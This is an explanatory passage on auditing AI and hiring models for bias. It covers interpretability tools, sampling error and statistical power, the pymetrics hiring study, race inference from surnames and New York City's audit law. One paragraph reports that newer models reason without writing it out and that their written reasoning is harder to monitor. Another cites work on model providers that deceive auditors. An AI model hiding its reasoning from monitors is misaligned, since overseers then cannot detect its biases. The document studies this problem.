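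Similarly, Méloux and colleagues point to reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat each explanation as an estimate with a margin of error and test it against specific alternatives. An auditor could repeat her analysis with a random vector of the same length as the gender vector. If the random vector changed the loan decisions as much, the result would have nothing to do with gender.

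Researchers have also become less hopeful about explaining a large model completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. For now, even an auditor with access to every weight in a large model cannot expect a full account of why it refused someone a loan.

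One reason to want even partial tools is that written reasoning may become less useful for finding bias. In the same update, Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning already omitted many of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, and if models write down less of what affects their answers, reading that reasoning will expose even fewer of them.

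A newer tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activations. Some descriptions showed that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from context.

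This could help an auditor notice a trait she hadn't thought to test. But the training directly rewards only the reconstruction, not whether the descriptions are true or easy to understand. The auditor would still need to change the trait and compare the decisions.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the partial reconstruction of COMPAS, thinks developers should avoid this problem when the stakes are high by building models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. She also describes possible replacements for black boxes in criminal justice, health care and computer vision.

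A readable model would save an auditor most of the work described above. If a lender used a published weighted sum of ten inputs, anyone could see how much each input counted without using a steering vector. The same would be true of COMPAS if its maker published the weights.

The obvious objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. A complex model can find patterns that a short formula misses, and mistakes hurt people. In a hypothetical case where a readable model judged 85 per cent of 10,000 applicants correctly and a complex one judged 87 per cent correctly, choosing the readable model would mean 200 more wrong decisions. In some real cases there may be no difference. A lender can find out by training both kinds of model on the same records and testing them on cases not used in training.

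Even then, the comparison depends on how well the recorded outcome measures what matters. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped the sick Black patients whom the health-care tool overlooked. A readable model that is slightly less accurate at predicting a flawed label may be no less useful.

The objection is stronger when the input is text. A person can read a formula that uses income and debts, but no short formula can take in a whole CV or a doctor's notes. A person or a model first has to turn the text into a few inputs, such as years of experience or a communication score. If a language model does that, it could give a lower score to someone who writes in African American English, and the readable formula would pass the bias on.

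Readable models can also be biased. Amsterdam built one to screen welfare applications, and it still treated groups unequally in a trial. DUO's student-finance rule was readable too, but nobody could have learned from reading it alone that it flagged students with a non-European migration background more often.

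## Why is bias against small groups hard to measure?

DUO's auditors found the bias by counting, but counting works badly for small groups because chance has a large effect on their results. If a model selects two of a group's five applicants, one more rejection would halve the group's selection rate. This makes it hard to tell bias against a small group from chance.

### Sampling error and the z-test

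Suppose a model would select half of a group's applicants in the long run. Out of 100 applicants it will usually select between 40 and 60. Out of 25 it could easily select anywhere from 8 to 17, which is 32 to 68 per cent. This variation is called sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here, s is the true selection rate and n is the number of applicants. At a rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 applicants and 10 points for 25. Halving the error takes four times as many applicants.

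To judge whether chance could explain a gap between two groups, auditors often use the two-proportion z-test. It divides the observed gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If a model treats both groups alike, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time. By convention, a result that far from zero is called statistically significant.

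The employer in the first section selected 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 38 of 100 from the other. The test gives z = 0.12 ÷ 0.070 = 1.7, which is not significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z would be 5.4, which is significant.

Statistical significance does not measure how much a gap matters. With a million applicants in each group, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. This is why US hiring guidance also uses the impact ratio.

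### Statistical power

A result that isn't significant may mean that the model is fair, or that the auditor had too little data. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For the z-test, it is approximately the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve exceeds

(1.96 × e₀ − d) ÷ e₁

where d is the true gap, e₀ is the bottom half of the z formula, and e₁ is the standard error of the gap at the true rates:

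e₁ = √(s₁ × (1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂ × (1 − s₂)/n₂)

If the employer's true selection rates were 50 and 38 per cent, a test with 100 applicants in each group would detect the difference about 40 per cent of the time. With 300 in each group, it would detect the difference 84 per cent of the time, a little above the 80 per cent power that researchers usually aim for.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of real hiring decisions, shows how much the choice of group and sample can matter. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with software from one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics gave the researchers the data and could ask them to remove confidential information, but could not veto their findings.

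Applicants to these positions played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count the other 41.8 per cent of applications as rejections, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all.

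Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white people and 52.5 per cent of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and every other racial group also passed. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from combined data.

But the US guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The table counts the positions that showed adverse impact (a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z-test), before and after correcting for the number of tests.

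| Group | Recommended overall | Positions analysed | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

The 82 positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants were 10.6 per cent of those analysed, but they attracted more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. About 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and 18.5 per cent of Asian applicants applied to at least one. If these models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black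 people and 29,320 from Asian people.

The combined figures could hide a disparity in one position. Imagine an employer with four positions, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. For three of the positions, the employer selects 50 people from each group. For the fourth, it selects 50 from A and only 30 from B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.6. In total, the employer selects 200 of 400 people from A and 180 of 400 from B, which gives a ratio of 0.9.

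Combining similar jobs also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. An audit that combines data from a vendor's clients, as official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow, could miss adverse impact in a particular job. Combining jobs can also show adverse impact where no individual job does. If one group applies more often to jobs with very low selection rates, its overall selection rate will be lower even if the groups are selected at equal rates within every job.

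### The cost of testing many positions

Testing positions one at a time produces false alarms. If 1,000 models all treated two groups equally, about 50 would still show a significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by how unlikely each would be if there were no bias. The limit for the result in place k is

limit = (k ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

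In 1,000 tests, the tenth-strongest result meets its limit only if its probability is below 0.0005. The auditor accepts the lowest-ranked result that meets its own limit, along with every result ranked above it. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted results should be false alarms.

The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Chance probably explains some of the 40 that dropped out, but a real gap will also drop out if the group is too small to produce a strong result. Bommasani and colleagues note that an enforcement agency might investigate just one employer, so the uncorrected results may be just as legally relevant.

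A test of one position can also miss real bias. The following example uses averages from the pymetrics data and is not a result from the study. Only 3.57 per cent of all applicants identified themselves as Black and 14.23 per cent as white, so a position with 2,404 applications would have about 86 Black and 342 white applicants who recorded their race. If the model's true selection rates were 40 per cent for Black applicants and 50 per cent for white applicants, the observed gap would have to reach 11.8 points to be significant, more than the true gap of 10. The z-test would detect the bias only about 38 per cent of the time.

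More data on white applicants would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 86 Black applicants. Even if the auditor knew the white selection rate exactly, the test's power would rise only to about 46 per cent. The test would have more power for positions with more applicants and less for positions with fewer, so the study probably missed some biased positions.

The study is good evidence that pymetrics's models recommended Black and Asian applicants less often for many jobs. It does not show that any employer broke the law, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work, and did not know whether a fairer model would have worked equally well for the employers. Models that screen CVs may also behave differently from models based on games.

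### Rejection by several employers at once

A test of one position also cannot show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. The pymetrics data can, because each applicant had one identifier across all employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4 per cent from all ten.

If every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, 6 per cent of people applying to four positions (0.5⁴) and 0.1 per cent of those applying to ten (0.5¹⁰) would be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. The 4 per cent figure represents only about 21 people, because only 522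 people applied to exactly ten positions, compared with nearly 36,000 who applied to four.

This is partly because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to get the same score from the other. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

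For comparison, Kline and colleagues had earlier sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if each company had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect, because Kline's team recorded calls from employers, used only entry-level jobs and rarely sent an identical CV twice. It still suggests that sharing a vendor makes companies more likely to reject the same applicants.

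People can avoid some of this by applying more widely. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful passed 52 of them. But when the simulation limited applicants to positions that people like them had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Without a measure of applicants' ability, nobody can tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

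### When a group is too small for any result to count

Some groups are so small that even if a model refused every member, the disparity would not be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a model refuses 90 per cent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the disparity to be significant.

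If a model refuses 90 per cent of people regardless of group, the probability that it refuses all 20 members of a small group is 0.9²⁰ = 12 per cent, so 20 refusals in a row could easily be bad luck. For 35 members, the probability is 0.9³⁵ = 2.5 per cent, the usual cutoff for statistical significance when testing for a gap in one direction.

The number of refusals needed for a statistically significant result depends on how common refusals are overall. If a model refuses 30 per cent of people, 6 refusals in a group of 10 are enough. If it refuses half, 9 are needed. Bias is therefore hardest to detect where nearly everyone fails, as in hiring. If there is one hire for every 291 applications, more than 1,000 members of a group would have to apply without one success before the result was significant.

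Some auditors flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 points, instead of using significance tests. Ferrara and colleagues compared the two approaches by splitting the COMPAS records at random 20 times, training a model on each split and auditing it. For one small group, the fixed threshold signalled bias in about half of the splits, while their significance test gave the same result every time. For a large group in census records, the threshold missed a small gap that the test found significant.

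### Combining traits makes groups smaller

A model may treat Black women worse than both Black men and white women, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately can miss the problem. Groups defined by several traits, which researchers call intersectional, shrink quickly as traits are added. If half of the 86 Black applicants in the illustration are women and a fifth of those women are over 50, the auditor has only about 9 Black women over 50 to study. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test confirmed a gap of 15 points in about 95 per cent of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only about 9 per cent when it had 5.

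Checking more groups also requires more statistical tests, and so a stricter correction for false positives. Four races, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations, and adding disability as a yes-or-no trait makes 48.

Measured bias also depends on which group is used for comparison. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and gender, 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The equivalent figure was 35.4 per cent for Black men and 25.9 per cent for Black applicants as a whole. But the guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and dividing people into more groups tends to raise that highest rate, partly by chance. Some of the increase in adverse impact may come from this higher benchmark. The researchers conclude that the disparities resembled those for race alone,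 whatever the applicant's gender.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) created synthetic patient records for 16 diseases to test what an audit would catch. It measured gaps between groups in how often a model missed sick patients or wrongly flagged healthy ones. The gaps were largest when groups were defined by combinations of traits, such as race and insurance. But the smallest of these groups, uninsured Black patients, had only 30 people, and the paper did not test the results for these combinations for significance.

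Even bias involving a single trait could escape detection. The average gap between age groups was 11 points, but it was not significant for any disease because the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues warn that such a result is not evidence of equal treatment. The data are artificial, so the study provides no evidence about real patients, but a hospital could use the same calculation to check whether its own audit was too small.

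### Missing demographic data

A large group can also be small in the data if few of its members are recorded as belonging to it. About 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. If they had all stated their race and the mix of groups had stayed the same, the average position would have had about 214 Black and 851 white applicants. The test in the illustration would then have had a power of about 75 per cent instead of 38 per cent.

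Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing data led them to underestimate the harm, because they could not count affected applicants who left out their race and had to skip positions with too few answers. An underestimate is likely, but if applicants who answered differed from those who did not, the measured gap for any one position could be too high or too low.

Some data are missing because the law restricts their collection or use. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race on applications for loans other than mortgages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These rules protect privacy and make it harder to discriminate openly, but they can leave auditors unable to compare groups unless they find outside figures, as DUO's auditors did.

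Applicants may also distrust questions about their identity, and someone who has faced discrimination could reasonably fear that an employer will use her answers against her. If people like her leave these questions blank more often, the records will be least complete for those most at risk of discrimination. In the pymetrics data, 52 per cent of applicants had no answer recorded for gender, while only 0.17 per cent chose "prefer not to say". We can't tell from these data how many applicants left the question blank out of distrust, because employers could also stop the company from asking it.

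Companies have little reason to collect the missing data, since it could be used to show that they discriminated. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from collecting or sharing such data.

The US government is also requiring less demographic data from employers. From 1966, companies with at least 100 employees had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. In July the agency proposed ending these reports, which it called unnecessary and costly, and said they might encourage employers to discriminate in order to correct imbalances (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Civil rights groups replied that discrimination would become harder to prove. In December the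 commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). But Colorado will require the same data from July 2027, the law firm Littler reports.

The loss of these reports has a limited effect on audits of hiring models. The reports counted a company's workers but not the people it turned away, so they could raise suspicion about a model, but auditors couldn't use them to measure its selection rates. A separate plan would affect audits more directly. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the agency intends to drop the requirement to keep records that let people analyse hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an auditor may be unable to compare selection rates between groups.

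### Guessing race from names

When race is missing, researchers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method in the US is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, mention its use in voting-rights cases and in a system Meta announced for reducing racial bias in the delivery of adverts. For each race, the method multiplies two figures from the census:

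share of that race with the surname × share of local residents who are that race

If 0.6 per cent of Black people and 0.2 per cent of white people have a certain surname, and a neighbourhood is 20 per cent Black and 80 per cent white, then multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.0012 and 0.0016. A resident with that surname therefore has a 0.0012 ÷ 0.0028 = 43 per cent chance of being Black. In an audit, the standard method counts this person as 0.43 of a Black applicant and 0.57 of a white one.

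These probabilities can be exactly right and still produce a badly wrong estimate of bias. Take two sets of 1,000 applicants, one 80 per cent Black and the other 20 per cent Black, with everyone else white. An auditor knows these percentages but not who is who. In both sets, the model selects 40 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants, which makes 420 selections in the first set and 480 in the second. The standard method then estimates

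Black selection rate = (0.8 × 420 + 0.2 × 480) ÷ 1,000 = 43.2 per cent

white selection rate = (0.2 × 420 + 0.8 × 480) ÷ 1,000 = 46.8 per cent

The true gap is 10 points, but the estimated gap is 3.6. The auditor would need nearly eight times as many applicants to detect a 3.6-point gap as reliably as a 10-point one.

The error arises because the method assumes that people with the same surname and address get the same treatment whatever their race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that estimates are biased when this assumption is false, and argues that it often will be. *ℓBISG* (2026) explains that a newer correction, BIRDiE, instead assumes that people of the same race in the same place get the same treatment whatever their name. This assumption is often more plausible, but it may fail for a hiring model that reacts to names, as the models in Karvonen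 and Marks's tests did.

Guessing race from names also works worst for the groups that are hardest to measure. The census list covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). For rarer surnames, the method has to rely on the address alone. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which studies LinkedIn members, notes that the method is reportedly less accurate for younger people and that its six categories may be too broad. *ℓBISG* proposes using lists of names associated with a group, which could extend the method to groups missing from the census tables, but like the other methods, it gives people no say in whether someone guesses their race.

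### Ways to get more from small numbers

An auditor can enlarge a group by pooling several years of data, similar jobs or related groups. This helps if the model treats everyone in the pool alike, but it can hide bias if the model treats them differently, as the pymetrics results show. Counting Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese applicants together as "Asian" could hide bias against one of these groups, and some communities object to such official categories altogether. Pooling jobs also counts some people more than once, and four rejections of one person based on the same games are weaker evidence than rejections of four different people.

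A compromise is to pull each small group's rate part of the way towards the overall rate:

estimate = (n × group's rate + k × overall rate) ÷ (n + k)

The number k sets how much weight the overall rate gets. If a model selects 2 of a group's 10 members and half of all applicants, setting k at 20 gives an estimated selection rate for the group of (2 + 10) ÷ 30 = 40 per cent. This reduces false alarms caused by chance. But if the model really selects only 20 per cent of the group, the estimate shrinks a gap of 30 percentage points to 10. To use the formula, the auditor has to assume that the group resembles everyone else, which is what the audit is meant to test.

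This is a simple example of Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior. Ferrara and colleagues use a prior that treats all selection rates as equally likely. Their software updates it with the numbers selected and refused, then draws many plausible pairs of rates, one for the group and one for everyone else. It calculates the gap in each pair and checks whether 95 per cent of the gaps fall in a range that excludes zero. They use this method when any of the counts is below 30, because the ordinary test is unreliable for such small counts.

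The Bayesian method, which is also the source of the 35-person limit, describes the uncertainty better but cannot remove it. If a model rejects all three members of a group, the method gives a range of about 1 to 60 per cent for the group's true selection rate. A prior based on earlier evidence could narrow that range, but people who disagree about the evidence could then reach different conclusions from the same data.

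Targeted sampling adds information by deliberately including more members of the small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. For a power of 80 per cent, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁/q + v₂/(1 − q)) ÷ d²

Here q is the first group's share of the sample, d is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and each v is a group's selection rate multiplied by its rejection rate. If a group makes up 2 per cent of applicants and the true selection rates are 40 and 50 per cent, the auditor would need a random sample of about 9,600 people, but only about 770 if the sample had equal numbers from both groups.

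Singh and colleagues recommend sampling more people from the group whose results vary more, because equal samples are not always the most efficient. They also show that some measures of bias need more data than others. In their example of a model that predicted people's incomes, comparing how often it correctly identified high earners in each group took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often it made favourable decisions.

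To test a model on more members of a small group, an auditor has to find them and run the model on their details, and volunteers may differ from real applicants. If only 12 members of a group have ever applied to an employer, the auditor can't get more past decisions by sampling differently. Paired tests avoid this limit because a tester can invent the applications, but they miss unnecessary requirements that apply to everyone.

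*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends describing the result for a very small group as unresolved and publishing the group's size, the raw gap and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor should then look for other evidence, such as the model's inputs, how a trait could affect them, and the organisation's documents about its practices.

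## Who decides what an auditor of a deployed system may see?

The remedies for small numbers, such as pooling several years of records or reading an organisation's documents, only work if an auditor can get those records and documents. A bank can examine its own files whenever it likes, but a journalist with the same question has to ask the bank, which may have good reasons to refuse and may also have something to hide.

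### Four routes to a deployed system

Auditors reach a system in use by four main routes. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though contracts and local laws vary.

| Who audits | Who sets the scope and measure | Data | Who decides on publication | What often blocks the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner | Its own records, plus the model if it built one | The owner | A vendor's trade secrets, if the owner bought the model |
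| A firm the owner pays | The client, within any legal rules | Whatever the client or vendor hands over | Usually the client | The contract, and gaps in the client's records |
| A regulator | The regulator, within its powers | Whatever it can legally demand | The regulator | Too few staff, or not knowing that the tool exists |
| Researchers or journalists | They do | Test queries, public records, leaks | They do | Terms of use, and trade-secret or privacy exemptions |

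A system's owner has the best access to it but the least reason to publish what it finds. The maker of the US health-care tool could repeat Obermeyer's analysis on far more patients than his team had. But an owner that also chooses the measure can reach a favorable result without lying. For example, pymetrics's own researchers passed its models on combined figures that hid disparities in particular jobs.

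A regulator can demand records that a company would never volunteer, but it must first know where to look. In August 2026, state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is progress, but a tool that an agency leaves off it will probably escape any audit.

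Researchers and journalists can ask whatever they like and publish what they find, but companies control much of the data they can collect. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using a browser extension to study political adverts, saying they had broken its terms against automated data collection. A company that knows an auditor's questions in advance can also shape its answers, most easily where one group is small. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the designs meant to prevent this.

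### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make the second route compulsory. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and hires the auditor.

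The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It need not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

If a tool produces scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median and the ratio between those shares. Employers can set a much higher cutoff, and then the reported ratio may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The reported ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 people, and 140 of them are men, the interview rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.43.

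The employer also decides whether the law applies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could therefore run the same model on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit. A rejected applicant can't see how much weight either employer gave the score.

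In the autumn of 2023, Wright's team trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

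Wright and colleagues warn against reading 18 out of 391 as a compliance rate of 5 per cent, because an employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

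Some employers may have had an audit done and kept it private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits did. Selective publication would explain the contrast, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

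### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

This seems to contradict the 9 in 386, but the two studies counted different things. A full audit has 2 ratios for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations, or 23 in all. If 2.3 per cent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, the share of audits with at least one would be

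1 − 0.977²³ = 41 per cent

Much of the difference may therefore come from counting audits instead of ratios. The later study also had many more audits.

More seriously, readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might contain few or none of its own decisions. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. In 62 per cent of audits, the researchers could not identify the job the tool was used for.

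Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports did. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the tool. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Most audits were also missing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question:

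lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + missing)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the applicants in the most selected group, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30 per cent and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. On this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that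 some companies presented as proof of fairness.

The law lets auditors omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the audits that Wright's team read, auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Such ratios would be mostly noise, but if auditors marked them as unresolved, applicants from those groups would at least know that nobody had cleared the tool.

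One auditing firm stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Its clients' tools may all have been good, or clients whose tools failed may never have posted the results. A complete public archive would settle the question, but the researchers knew of none kept by the city. Employers or auditors also sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

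### Enforcement, and what has changed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Relying on complaints was bound to work badly, because job seekers who don't know that an employer used a tool can't complain about it. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

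The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same material found at least 17 possible problems. They reported that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to adopt most of their recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

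Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. By April, his interests included alleged discrimination by AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described a strategy of enforcing existing laws. The department now also has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's November note to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

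Law firms sell advice on compliance, so they have a reason to make enforcement sound imminent. The extra staff matter more than the warnings because they could let the department look for unaudited tools itself. The department would still have to establish how much weight an employer gives a score before it could say the law applies.

### An agency that could not see inside its own system

An organization that agrees to an audit may be unable to give the auditor what she needs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports on an audit, published in August 2026, of Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The agency supplied about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access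 to TalentClue's matching rules or the results of any fairness tests the vendor had run.

Overall, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combined figure hid gaps at earlier stages. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the shortlisting rate was 7.4 per cent for women and 9.5 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.76. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records. They might never have registered, the searches might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them when preparing the data.

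The auditors couldn't tell whether these gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. Better access to TalentClue would have helped them answer only part of the question, because the agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used or the candidates a search left out. Analysts could filter by sex and age on the platform, but nobody recorded whether they did. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so the auditors couldn't rule out legitimate explanations for some of the gaps.

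Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit would have passed the system. That is true of the hiring totals, but an audit of the shortlisting stage might well have caught the gap between men and women, which was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and below 1.3 by 2022. The result would have depended on the year of the audit and on whether anyone counted the analysts' shortlists as the tool's decisions.

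Even this audit was confined to bias by the terms of its funding from an EU research project, although the auditors had also identified possible problems with privacy and governance. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, and Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, does that kind of work. The advice may still be right, given how much the gap changed in five years.

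### What journalists found in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud and help choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Few outsiders have had so much access to such a system, and the reporters needed about two years of freedom-of-information requests and negotiation to get it.

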